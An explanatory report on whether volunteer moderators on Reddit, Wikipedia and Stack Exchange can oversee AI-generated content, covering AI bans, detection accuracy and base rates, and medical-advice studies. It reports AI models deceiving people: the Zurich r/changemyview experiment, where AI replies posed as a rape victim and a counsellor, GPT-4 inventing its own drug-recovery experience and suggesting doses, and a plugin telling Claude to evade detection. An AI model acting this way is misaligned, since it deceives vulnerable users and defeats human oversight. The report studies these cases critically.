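# Volunteer community moderators as overseers of AI on online platforms

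## What volunteer moderators do, and what overseeing AI would require

Volunteer moderators are unpaid members of an online community who can remove other people's posts and restrict or ban their accounts. Reddit (a network of discussion forums), Wikipedia and Stack Exchange (a family of question-and-answer websites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers) all depend on them. Many communities on these platforms are domain communities, which keep to a single subject, such as medicine, history or statistics, and draw people who know it well. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, both members and the organisations that own the sites have been adding AI-generated text to all three platforms.

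Domain communities seem well placed to oversee that text because they already read much of what appears on their pages, and some of their members could tell a sound answer from a dangerous one. But a host company owns the platform they work on. Commercial firms own Reddit and Stack Exchange, and a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, owns Wikipedia.

### How each platform chooses its moderators

Reddit has more than 100,000 forums, called subreddits, according to Pringle (2026) in *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*. Whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and can pick others. Subreddits that need more moderators advertise on a recruitment page, often for someone in a particular time zone who can give about three hours a day. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* that only existing moderators or Reddit staff can grant the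 role, so members have no vote.

Moderators can also be removed from above. According to The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears*, a Reddit employee told moderators in 2023 that only staff can remove a community's most senior moderator. The most senior moderator has great power over the others. *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama* (Bennett, 2025) described protests in r/Art after an artist who had posted about prints of his work was banned. One moderator then locked the forum and removed all the others. A new team took over and moved to lift the ban. In March 2026 Reddit began to limit each moderator to five communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors.

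Subreddit moderators both write and enforce their community's rules. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 distinct rules from 5,225 communities, about thirteen per community. Some rules are very demanding. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, writes as a moderator of AskHistorians, where the team removes every answer that is not in-depth, including jokes, bare links and short replies. Readers' votes favour the earliest answers, which puts good ones at a disadvantage because they take time to write.

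Reddit's employees, called "admins" on the site, enforce a sitewide policy on top of these local rules, but volunteers and the software they configure do most of the removing. Moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, by Reddit's count, out of 154 million that moderators, staff or the posters themselves took down. Automated systems carried out 68.6% of the moderators' removals, leaving some 25 million done by hand. The best known of these systems is Automoderator, which acts on words and patterns that moderators specify. A Reddit moderator can remove someone else's comment but cannot edit it, according to a MakeUseOf guide to the job. So if one sentence in a long AI answer is dangerous, the moderator must take down the whole answer or reply underneath it.

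Stack Exchange spreads the work more widely. Users on its 173 sites earn reputation points when others find their questions and answers useful, and as the points accumulate, the software lets them edit other people's posts and vote to close or delete them. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) calls reputation a "(very) rough measurement" of how far the community trusts someone. A small number of elected moderators rank above these users, though Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018) says people often confuse the two groups. Ordinary users need several votes to close a question, but an elected moderator's single vote is binding, according to the help pages of Server Fault, the site for system administrators.

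Stack Exchange moderators are elected and serve for life unless they resign or, very rarely, the company removes them, according to the company's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?* On new sites, company staff may appoint temporary moderators. Of the three platforms, Stack Exchange ties power most closely to subject knowledge, because users earn reputation mainly by answering well. Even so, its *Moderator Agreement* requires moderators to accept the company's terms, and any later versions, to keep their access.

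Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so correcting an error requires no special status. Administrators are experienced editors who can also delete pages, lock them against editing and block accounts. Other editors choose them, either after publicly examining the candidate's record or by ballot. Administrators have no extra say over what an article should state. Editors discuss policy in requests for comment, which are open discussions that commonly run for about a month. An editor who took no side then closes the discussion by summarizing the consensus, weighing the arguments as well as how many editors support them. Editors with subject knowledge gather in WikiProjects, groups that look after the articles in one field. WikiProject Medicine includes doctors, but it has no formal powers, so a cardiologist who belongs to it must persuade other editors with published sources like anyone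 else.

### Four kinds of platform AI

Suppose a member of a medical forum writes that she has taken a beta blocker for angina for two years, feels well and would like to stop. An AI answer appears under her post with the advice that she can simply stop taking the tablets because her symptoms have gone. This is dangerous because stopping a beta blocker abruptly can bring the chest pain back and sometimes cause a heart attack, so doctors lower the dose in steps. One of the forum's moderators is a pharmacist and recognizes the danger, but her options for dealing with the answer depend on how it came to be posted.

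A platform-run AI feature is a product that the host company itself adds to the site, such as Reddit Answers, which Reddit described to investors as its "AI-powered search feature". By the end of 2025 the company was merging it with the site's main search, and more than 80 million people a week were searching on Reddit. Moderators can remove what members post, but they can remove a company feature only if the company gives them that power. In 2025, when Reddit Answers gave dangerous advice on pain relief, moderators of medical communities found that they could not turn it off.

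Another member might instead have put the question to a chatbot and pasted the reply under his own account. The pharmacist has all her usual powers over this AI-written post, but such posts are hard to recognise. Gilbert reports that the AskHistorians team, which used to spend its time assessing expertise, now also has to judge whether a human wrote the post. Deciding whether a machine wrote a text (detection) is a separate task from deciding whether the text is correct. Only correctness matters to the woman with angina, and a forum that bans AI-written posts may still leave up the same bad advice from a human.

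It is also possible that an AI agent, not a person, chose to answer her. An agent is an AI program that selects and carries out actions without someone approving each one. For example, it might run an account, read new posts and decide which to reply to. Reddit's sitewide rules class AI agents as "apps", which must register and identify themselves as automated. The pharmacist can ban the account once she notices it. Wikipedia's editors claim a stronger power, since their policy requires a bot's operator to get approval before the bot runs.

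Moderators also use AI. Reddit's Rules Hub uses a language model to decide whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. If the forum had a rule against telling people to stop prescribed medicines, the tool might catch the beta-blocker answer even though it contains no forbidden word. Moderators write the rules, choose whether the tool flags, holds or removes a post, can test a rule on old posts first, and can read logs of why the system acted (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Of the four kinds of platform AI, this one gives a community the most control over the AI's day-to-day behaviour.

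But the company still supplies the model. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit plans for Rules Hub and related tools to take over Automoderator's enforcement work, and that all trusted automation will eventually run inside the company's own system. Moderators would then depend on Reddit for the tool they use to check everything else.

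Company and community policies on AI are easy to confuse. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gathered the published policies of 40 social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content. The companies wrote all of these policies, some of which cover what members post and some the output of the platform's own AI tools. By contrast, a subreddit's moderators write its ban on AI-written posts and can change it.

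### What counts as oversight

To oversee an AI, a community must be able to see its output, judge it, act on it, and have the action last. The pharmacist has to find the beta-blocker answer, or hear of it from a member, before anyone follows it. She has to recognise that it is wrong and have some way to remove or correct it, and that change has to last. If the company restores the answer the next morning, or the same system gives the same advice under the next patient's post, she has exercised very little oversight.

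Making an action last can therefore take more than a single removal. Wu and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory, distinguish the operational rules of daily work from a collective layer, where participants can revise those rules, and a constitutional layer, where they settle who has a say in making them. Taking down one answer is operational, while deciding to keep AI answers about medicines out of the forum is collective. Guaranteeing the community a voice before the host company launches an AI answer feature would be constitutional, and the community's formal influence is weakest at that layer.

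Ordinary moderation resembles overseeing AI but deals mostly with people. Someone whose post is removed can ask why, appeal, learn the rule or leave. Moderators can also settle most cases of spam, abuse or off-topic posting without knowing whether, for example, a claim about a drug is true. With AI output, the only question is often whether the claim is true, and removing it may not change the system that produced it.

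Rating outputs is another separate task, in which AI developers collect people's scores for a model's answers and use them to train the model. A low score for the beta-blocker answer might make similar advice rarer in a later version, but it doesn't help the woman reading the answer now. The developer alone decides how much the score counts.

An outside audit can reveal patterns that no moderator would notice from single cases. Southern (2026), in *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds*, reported that Reddit's AI search tended to select formal, highly upvoted comments and selected the language of personal experience less often. Moderators of a medical forum would want to know this, because a popular comment can be wrong and another patient's account of stopping too fast may be more useful. But an outside auditor has no power to remove an answer.

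### The case for community oversight

The argument that domain communities could oversee AI in their fields needs six premises.

1. The community can see the outputs. If the beta-blocker answer appears only on the screen of the woman who searched for it, the pharmacist never learns of it and her knowledge is of no use.

2. The community can judge them. If its moderators cannot tell safe advice from unsafe, they will leave some bad answers up and take some good ones down. An answer that survives their review may then look more trustworthy than it did before, which could be worse than having no review.

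3. The community has authority to act. Without it the pharmacist can only post a warning underneath and hope that the patient reads that too.

4. The host company will respect the action. If this is false, a removal lasts only as long as it suits the company, which controls the software and, on Reddit, can replace the moderators. Stack Exchange's moderators met the problem in 2023, when the company asked them to stop banning users for posting AI-generated content and a strike followed.

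5. Volunteers will keep doing the work. If they drift away, the first four premises may all be true on paper while the answer sits unread over a weekend. An AI system can produce another answer in seconds, at almost no cost, and checking it uses up part of somebody's evening.

6. Their decisions are legitimate, meaning that they come from people with a defensible claim to decide for the community, under rules that members can know and contest. If they are not, the same power that removes bad advice about beta blockers can serve a faction that removes good advice about vaccines.

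If all six premises hold, a community can oversee AI output in its field. If any of the first five fails, oversight happens badly or not at all. Oversight may still work well without the sixth, legitimacy, but it might not be desirable.

Requiring all six premises to hold at once is demanding. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only about a one in four chance that all of them held. The premises are surely not independent, since tired moderators also judge worse, and a company that ignores its volunteers gives them a reason to quit. Each premise can also hold in some cases and fail in others. A community may be able to see every AI-written post but hardly any output from a platform-run feature, or judge advice on common drugs well but advice on rare ones poorly.

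One objection is that no one else meets this standard either. Company staff have the authority and the access, but they are few relative to the volume of material, and they lack the pharmacist's training. Reddit's figures, from a filing under a California law, suggest the difference in capacity. Among items that users or automated systems had flagged as possible hate in the last quarter of 2023, community moderators made the first removal in 442,298 cases and employees working by hand in 33,264. The figures don't show whether the volunteers decided correctly, and spotting a slur is much easier than spotting an unsafe way to stop a heart drug.

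## Rules against AI-written posts, and how well volunteers detect them

Volunteer moderators can use all their usual powers on AI-written posts, and many communities have banned such posts altogether. A ban spares moderators from checking whether each AI answer is correct. But they then have to work out which posts are AI-written, and they may punish someone innocent when they guess wrong.

### Bans on Stack Overflow and Reddit

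Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers on December 5, 2022, five days after OpenAI released the chatbot. In their announcement, they said that too many of the answers were wrong, that the wrong ones usually looked plausible, and that people who knew nothing about a question were posting them in bulk. Only readers with some expertise could spot the wrong answers, and the site didn't have enough of those readers.

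The moderators called this ban temporary, but a broader one replaced it that covers all generative AI. Members may not even use a chatbot to reword an answer they wrote themselves. The ban removes correct AI answers too, which its supporters accept because the alternative is to test each one. It applies only to Stack Overflow, and other Stack Exchange sites can set their own rules.

Each subreddit on Reddit sets its own rules on AI content. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits and looked for ones about AI. Few subreddits had one, but the number more than doubled in about a year. Larger subreddits were more likely to have an AI rule, as were those about art or celebrities. Those where people support each other through difficulties were less likely to have one. Many of the rules were about images. When moderators gave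 reasons, they often mentioned quality and authenticity. These figures are about two years old and probably understate how common AI rules have become.

The same research group had also interviewed 15 Reddit moderators, who together looked after more than 100 subreddits, about why they wrote such rules (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*). Some had practical worries, such as a flood of poor posts. Others objected on principle because they wanted their members to be talking to people. These moderators would still consider an accurate AI-written post a violation, so checking facts could not replace detecting AI writing.

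### English Wikipedia's ban

English Wikipedia reached its ban in stages. In August 2025 its editors gave administrators the power to delete some AI-generated articles without the usual seven-day discussion, as heise online reported in *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. An article qualified if it contained words that a chatbot had plainly addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or if its citations were fabricated or absurd. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of a computer science article that cites research on beetles.

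These signs suit a fast procedure because a second editor can confirm them in minutes. They also show that whoever submitted the article did not read it carefully. Editors have since widened the rule to cover "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and listed more technical signs that count as proof. Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) reported the change in *Again and Again*, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*.

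Deleting whole articles did not address AI text that people added to existing ones. In November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline against using LLMs to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover existing articles either, and many editors considered it a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

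The full ban followed on March 20, 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits editors from using an LLM to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions.

The first exception lets editors ask an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing, but they must review the suggestions themselves, and the LLM may not add content. Editors soon narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits" in the wording that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduced. An LLM can change a sentence's meaning while polishing it. If a source reports that a drug "may reduce" deaths and the LLM changes this to "reduces", the source no longer supports the claim.

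The second exception lets editors use an LLM to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages, provided they know the original language well enough to check the result.

News reports give different counts for the vote. Quartz reported 40 to 2, others reported 44 to 2, and Adair wrote only of "more than 40 editors". Support was overwhelming by any of these counts, though a tally alone does not settle a request for comment.

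Earlier proposals had divided editors, but Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told 404 Media that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were "turning to genuine worry", as quoted in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026). AI agents were a new worry. Earlier that month a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had been writing articles, and Lebleu pointed out to Adair that an agent can work around the clock and do more damage than any human editor. The German Wikipedia had already adopted its own ban in February, with the support of almost two-thirds of participants, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

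The English guideline also warns editors not to sanction people for style alone, because some people naturally write like an LLM. It recommends checking whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies and looking at the person's other recent edits. This makes the ban less dependent on detecting AI text. If a paragraph makes claims that its sources don't support, editors can remove it, whoever wrote it, under rules much older than ChatGPT.

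### How volunteers look for AI text

Wikipedia editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair AI-generated articles. A few of them had noticed unnatural writing that looked like a chatbot's, they told 404 Media (*The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*). The project has since published instructions for other volunteers.

Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* describes the search step by step. An editor first searches Wikipedia for phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "stands as a testament", preferably several at once, then looks through the article's history for the edit that added the text. If that edit predates 2023, which happens "startlingly often" according to the guide, a human almost certainly wrote the passage. The editor then reads the cited sources, removes citations to works that don't exist along with the claims attached to them, and checks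 that the remaining sources support the text. If little of the article is left, the editor can cut it down to a few lines or propose deleting it.

The project's best-known work is Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, a catalogue of clues with real examples. Editors explain there that many of the clues exist because an LLM tends to choose the words that are most likely across many similar texts. It therefore replaces unusual facts with generic praise, which makes the text vaguer and more exaggerated. For example, it might call the inventor of the first train-coupling device "a revolutionary titan of industry".

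The signs of AI writing go out of date as the models change. The word "delve" pointed to text from 2023 or early 2024. By October 2026, the most common signs included Markdown (formatting symbols that chatbots use and Wikipedia does not), AI-written edit summaries (the short notes in which editors explain a change), and disclaimers about which sources were available. The page advises editors not to just remove these signs, because that would leave the false claims in place and make them harder to find.

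Publishing the catalogue also helps people who want to avoid detection. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a plugin that tells Anthropic's Claude to avoid the patterns in Wikipedia's catalogue, as Ars Technica reported.

The most objective signs may also miss most AI text. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and scholars write for Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a commercial detector, which flagged 178. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, only 7% of them, about a dozen, cited sources that did not exist, but more than two-thirds cited real and relevant sources that did not contain the information. An editor who only checked that each source existed would have passed nearly all of the flagged articles.

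Reddit moderators have less evidence to go on, because comments there usually have no citations to check. The moderators whom Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed relied on cues that took time to apply and were often wrong. The moderators still thought that explaining the rules to members had limited the disruption. One guessed that "there has to be a lot that we're missing", a remark quoted in the paper's title.

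### How accurate people are

Most people are bad at recognizing AI text. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) showed 4,600 participants short self-descriptions like those in dating, rental and job profiles, some written by people and some by AI. Participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They tended to judge text as human-written if it used the first person, contractions or stories about family, which a language model can easily produce. The experiments used models older than ChatGPT.

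The advice page on signs of AI writing cites a 2025 study of German theses in which people recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

People who often use chatbots for writing are much better at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, asked people to judge nonfiction articles, half of them AI-generated. People who seldom used LLMs did little better than chance. Those who often used them for writing correctly identified about 90% of the AI text and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human text, according to the advice page's summary. When five of these frequent users voted on 300 articles, the majority was wrong about only one. They did well even when the researchers had an AI paraphrase its text or try to make it sound human.

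This is the best evidence that volunteers could detect AI-written posts, since the people who clean up AI text every week probably resemble the experts. But the result may not carry over to an ordinary forum. The experts read whole articles, while a Reddit comment may be three sentences long. The experts also knew that half of the articles were AI-generated. Those articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which all date from 2024, several generations ago.

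*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors partly measured how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary.

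The best current detection tools seem much better. Researchers working with Wiki Education ran student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release through one such tool, Pangram, which classified all of them as human. These edits are a good test because nobody could have written them with a chatbot. Pangram still made mistakes on some newer drafts, especially bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. Pangram's makers give Wiki Education free access, which gives it a reason to favor the tool, but its staff also checked the flagged articles by hand.

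Wikipedia's editors don't accept a high score from an AI detector as a valid ground for speedy deletion, and under the cleanup guide, they should never use a score as the only evidence in an accusation.

### Why many flagged posts may be human

The number of false accusations an expert makes depends on both the expert's accuracy and how much of the text is AI-written to begin with (the base rate). The cleanup guide leaves out the base rate when it concludes that an expert who is right 90% of the time and tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably accused one innocent editor, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

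Suppose that 5% of the posts in a forum are AI-written, and that a reviewer catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, 500 are AI-written, and the reviewer flags 450 of them. The other 9,500 are human, and the reviewer flags 475 of them. Just over half of the 925 flagged posts are therefore human, even though the reviewer is right about nearly 95% of all posts. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only 3.3% of human posts, as the experts did, about 41% of the flagged posts would still be human.

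The share of innocent people among those flagged falls quickly as AI text becomes more common:

| AI-written share of posts | AI posts flagged, per 10,000 | Human posts flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flagged posts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

A base rate of 5% is realistic for some communities. Pangram flagged just under 6% of Wiki Education's articles. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set detectors to flag only 1% of older articles, and the detectors then flagged over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024.

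Moderators, however, mostly look at posts that members have reported or that already seem odd, and a larger share of those will be AI-written than of posts overall. If half of them are AI-written, as in the bottom row of the table, only one flagged post in twenty is human. When someone runs the same test over every post on the site, a larger share of the flagged posts will be human.

A second piece of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the reviewer applies another test with the same error rates to the 925 flagged posts in the 5% example, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It would again flag 405 of the AI posts but only about 24 of the human ones, so fewer than 6% of the posts that failed both tests would be human. Two stylistic clues are not independent in this way, because a person who writes formally may show both. A false citation is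 better evidence, since writing formally does not lead people to invent journal articles. The overlap between stylistic clues is a good reason for Wikipedia's rule against imposing sanctions on style alone.

Wikipedia's editors have also begun to consider a person's history of using AI. The June 2026 version of Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a person's past edits without reviewing each one if the person has such a history and the edits match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. The person must also be blocked for using AI, be inactive, or have admitted using it and agreed to the clean-up. Otherwise, editors must discuss and approve the removal. A high proportion of the edits in such a group are AI-generated, so fewer edits made without AI should be lost.

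Any editor can restore the text by taking responsibility for it and checking its sources. This is sensible when volunteers don't have time to check all the suspect text, but accurate work can stay removed because nobody gets around to restoring it.

False accusations of using AI can hurt long-standing community members. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run web forums, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' standing describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article. The editor complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation, but neither took up the case. One person's account of an unresolved dispute can't establish how common such mistakes are, but it illustrates how hard an accusation is to disprove, since someone who wrote a paragraph alone usually has no record of doing so.

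Many students swore that they had written the flagged text themselves. Wiki Education's staff didn't need to establish who had written it, because they let text return to Wikipedia if a course instructor could confirm that it was accurate and find each fact in the source cited for it. When instructors checked, many found that the facts were not in the sources.

### The dispute at Stack Exchange

False positives led to a bitter dispute over AI between Stack Exchange and its moderators. In late May 2023 the company told moderators to stop suspending people for posting AI-generated answers in almost all cases. It argued that AI detectors were unreliable, that moderators were suspending many innocent people, most of them newcomers, and that the errors affected users in some countries more than others. Moderators denied relying on detectors and asked the company to test their accuracy. Many of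 them went on strike in early June.

The company had reason to distrust detectors, because the tools of that time performed so badly on text by people writing in a second language. But this doesn't show that moderators were making the same mistakes. Unlike a detector that only reads the text, moderators could also consider a person's earlier posts, how quickly several long answers had appeared, and whether the code made sense.

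In June the company published an analysis called *Chat GPT on the platform: Data, actions, and outcomes*. Its staff could not count AI answers directly, so they estimated the number from automatically saved drafts, which are fewer when someone pastes in an answer than when they type it. By this estimate, AI answers had become much rarer since the first weeks of ChatGPT. Suspensions had stayed high, however, and frequent answerers were leaving, so the company inferred that moderators were suspending people who had done nothing wrong.

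This inference is weak. People also paste answers they wrote themselves in another program, and someone can retype or edit a chatbot's answer on the page. Frequent answerers may have left because programmers were asking ChatGPT instead. Most importantly, neither the drafts nor the departures show how many of the suspended people were innocent. Finding that out would require checking a sample of suspensions against reliable knowledge of who wrote the posts.

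Moderators did not publish an error rate either. They and other users criticised the company's methods, but most of the evidence about individual suspensions was private. The company could have tested moderators by asking them to sort a mix of answers from before ChatGPT and new ones it had generated itself. Neither side published results from such a test, so the dispute never established how accurate the moderators were.

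In August 2023, Stack Exchange yielded and announced on its discussion site that it was withdrawing the policy, which its representative called "obviously flawed". It also apologized to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under the interim policy that followed, a moderator needed either one "strong" sign of AI authorship or several "weak" ones to justify an action, drawn from lists that the two sides had agreed on. Another list covered evidence that the company would not accept. Moderators did not have to file their reasons every time, but they had to be able to give them if the company asked.

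Moderators voted to keep the lists secret because publishing them would help people evade them. The company was willing to release at least a sample, although its representative personally advised against it. One moderator, posting as Journeyman Geek, called the signs common sense and reported working much as before, apart from the length of suspensions. But because the lists are secret, a suspended member can't see the standard the moderators applied, and an outsider can't test how well it works. Wikipedia's editors made their catalogue public. People have used it to disguise AI text, but an accused editor can also use it to dispute the accusation.

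Another commenter, ggorlen, asked why AI needed special rules. Moderators already use their own judgment to suspend people for spam and voting fraud, and ggorlen had seen no compelling evidence that they made more mistakes about AI. That is a fair point, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that they are equally accurate about AI either. Spam is also easier to recognize, because anyone can see that a post is advertising pills.

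### The experiment on r/changemyview

Moderators hear about false accusations because people complain, but they have no way to count the AI text that nobody notices. An unauthorized experiment on Reddit gave one community an unusually clear measure of how much AI text it had missed.

Members of r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". The subreddit's rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI text. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there to test how persuasive the replies were.

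The researchers used three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and assigned each reply at random to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post that it was answering.
- In the personalized condition, it also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had made from the person's posting history.
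- In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a model that they had trained further on replies that had earned deltas in the past.

The AI often invented personal histories to support its arguments. Using different accounts, it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers read each comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. They had falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

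In about four months they posted more than 1,700 comments. According to the researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, no user raised a concern that AI might have written them. The moderators didn't notice either, and learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025.

The AI comments were also persuasive. Personalized replies earned deltas about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, compared with 9% for the community-aligned model and roughly 3% for ordinary human replies. The human figure comes from existing comments on r/changemyview, where people choose which posts to answer, so comparing it with the AI rates is less reliable than comparing the three AI conditions with each other. Still, members don't seem to have found the AI replies suspicious or dull.

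The experiment shows that a community with a clear ban, active moderators and members who enjoy picking arguments apart can miss a careful operator for months. It doesn't show that moderators can't detect AI text at all. Nobody had asked these moderators to look for it, and 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day in a very busy forum. With so few AI comments, even an expert reviewer reading everything would have flagged far more humans than machines. The researchers had also read every comment first, so they could have caught any leftover chatbot phrases, and a made-up story about being assaulted has no source to check.

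The moderators' response was more effective than their detection. They filed an ethics complaint with the university, asking it to apologise publicly and block publication of the results. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to stop publication, reasoning that the study had yielded important insights and posed minimal risk of harm. Its ethics committee had earlier advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

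On April 26 the moderators told their members what had happened and listed the accounts involved, and news organizations around the world reported the story. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised a stricter ethics review for future studies, including consulting communities before experimenting on them.

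## Can a domain community tell whether an AI answer is correct and safe?

A moderator who has spotted an AI-written answer still has to judge whether it is right. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT 3.5's replies to questions about medicines. Evaluators at three levels of training, from beginner to expert, spotted the chatbot's answers almost every time.

All three groups found more factual errors in the chatbot's answers than in the physicians'. Even the beginners noticed a difference, which is encouraging for domain communities. However, the evaluators could tell which answers came from the chatbot and may have judged those more harshly. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes for reviewers to find.

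### Credentials, sources and votes

Moderators cannot verify every answer, so communities use shortcuts. On r/AskDocs and r/medical_advice, subreddits where people ask strangers medical questions, members who prove they work in health care get a label beside their username. According to Zhao's *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, members of r/medical_advice get the label by uploading a photo of their work badge next to their handwritten username.

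Checking a badge photo keeps out casual impostors, but it doesn't show that an orthopedic nurse knows about heart drugs or that a doctor's knowledge is up to date. Image generators have also made these photos easier to fake. The resulting label is attached to the account rather than the text, so if a verified nurse pastes in a chatbot's reply about angina, readers will see a nurse's label next to it.

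Some evidence suggests that labelled members do contribute more. *ALFA* (2025) compared the questions that r/AskDocs members put to patients with questions from AI models trained for the purpose. A language model acting as judge rated the labelled experts' questions above the AI's about 51% of the time, and other members' questions above the AI's 36% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers assumed that experts ask better questions and ran the comparison to test whether the judge's ratings reflected that.

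Labelled members are also scarce. Zhao counted about 528,000 comments on r/medical_advice up to March 2023, of which some 55,000 came from accounts with a medical label. Nurses wrote 54% of these, physicians 20% and students 12%. Even if each of these comments had been on a different post, fewer than a third of posts would have received one, and only about 6% would have received one from a physician. Posts about medication drew 2.3 comments on average, so a bad answer about beta blockers might have no competing answer. Zhao's figures do not measure whether the advice was right.

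Wikipedia's editors check a claim's sources rather than its author's credentials. Under their guideline on medical sources, health claims should rest on review articles, textbooks or the guidelines of major medical bodies, and generally not on single experiments. If a chatbot writes that a supplement prevents migraines and cites one trial with 40 patients, an editor can remove the claim without knowing anything about migraines. The rule is much less useful for catching omissions. An article could describe beta blockers accurately, with excellent sources, and never mention that stopping them suddenly is dangerous.

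On Stack Exchange, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. On Stack Overflow, these signals often reflect a test, because a programmer can copy the code, run it and see whether the error goes away. But people can also vote for an answer that merely looks right, which was one of the moderators' worries about ChatGPT. Votes on medical advice are even less reliable, because readers cast them before anyone knows what happened to the patient.

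### AI answers that fit in and are still dangerous

Moderators often judge a post by whether it follows the community's norms, and an AI can learn to follow them. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied five subreddits where people discuss recovery from opioid use. They first listed norms for replying to someone who asks for help, based on the subreddits' written rules, differences between upvoted and downvoted comments, and 61 earlier papers.

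The researchers then had a 2023 version of GPT-4 answer 17,341 real posts, and used another language model to judge whether each answer followed each norm. GPT-4 did well on many of the norms. About 94% of its answers respected anonymity, 80% used the community's own vocabulary, such as "subs" for the medicine Suboxone, and 75% acknowledged the person's struggles or achievements.

But 35% of the answers broke the norm against prescriptive guidance, for example by recommending specific doses or schedules for cutting down. Only about 5% cited a credible source, and those references tended to be vague.

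Some of the norms became dangerous when an AI followed them. Members value replies from people who have been through recovery themselves, and GPT-4 made up such experience. In one answer it wrote, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself". In another it claimed to have taken a specific starting dose and told the person to try a lower one. When someone wanted to stop their medication, it called the feeling "completely valid" and left out the risks.

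A moderator who looked for a warm tone, familiar slang and personal experience would have approved many of these answers. A personal story is some evidence that a human writer knows what withdrawal is like, but in an AI reply it makes the advice more persuasive without providing any such evidence. The norm against suggesting doses is more useful to a moderator, because a dose is easy to spot and the rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the post.

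Mittal and colleagues scored only the AI's replies, so their figures don't show whether human members suggest doses less often. The three researchers with clinical expertise who looked for risks read only 50 of the answers. Their examples show that these failures occur but give little indication of how common each one is.

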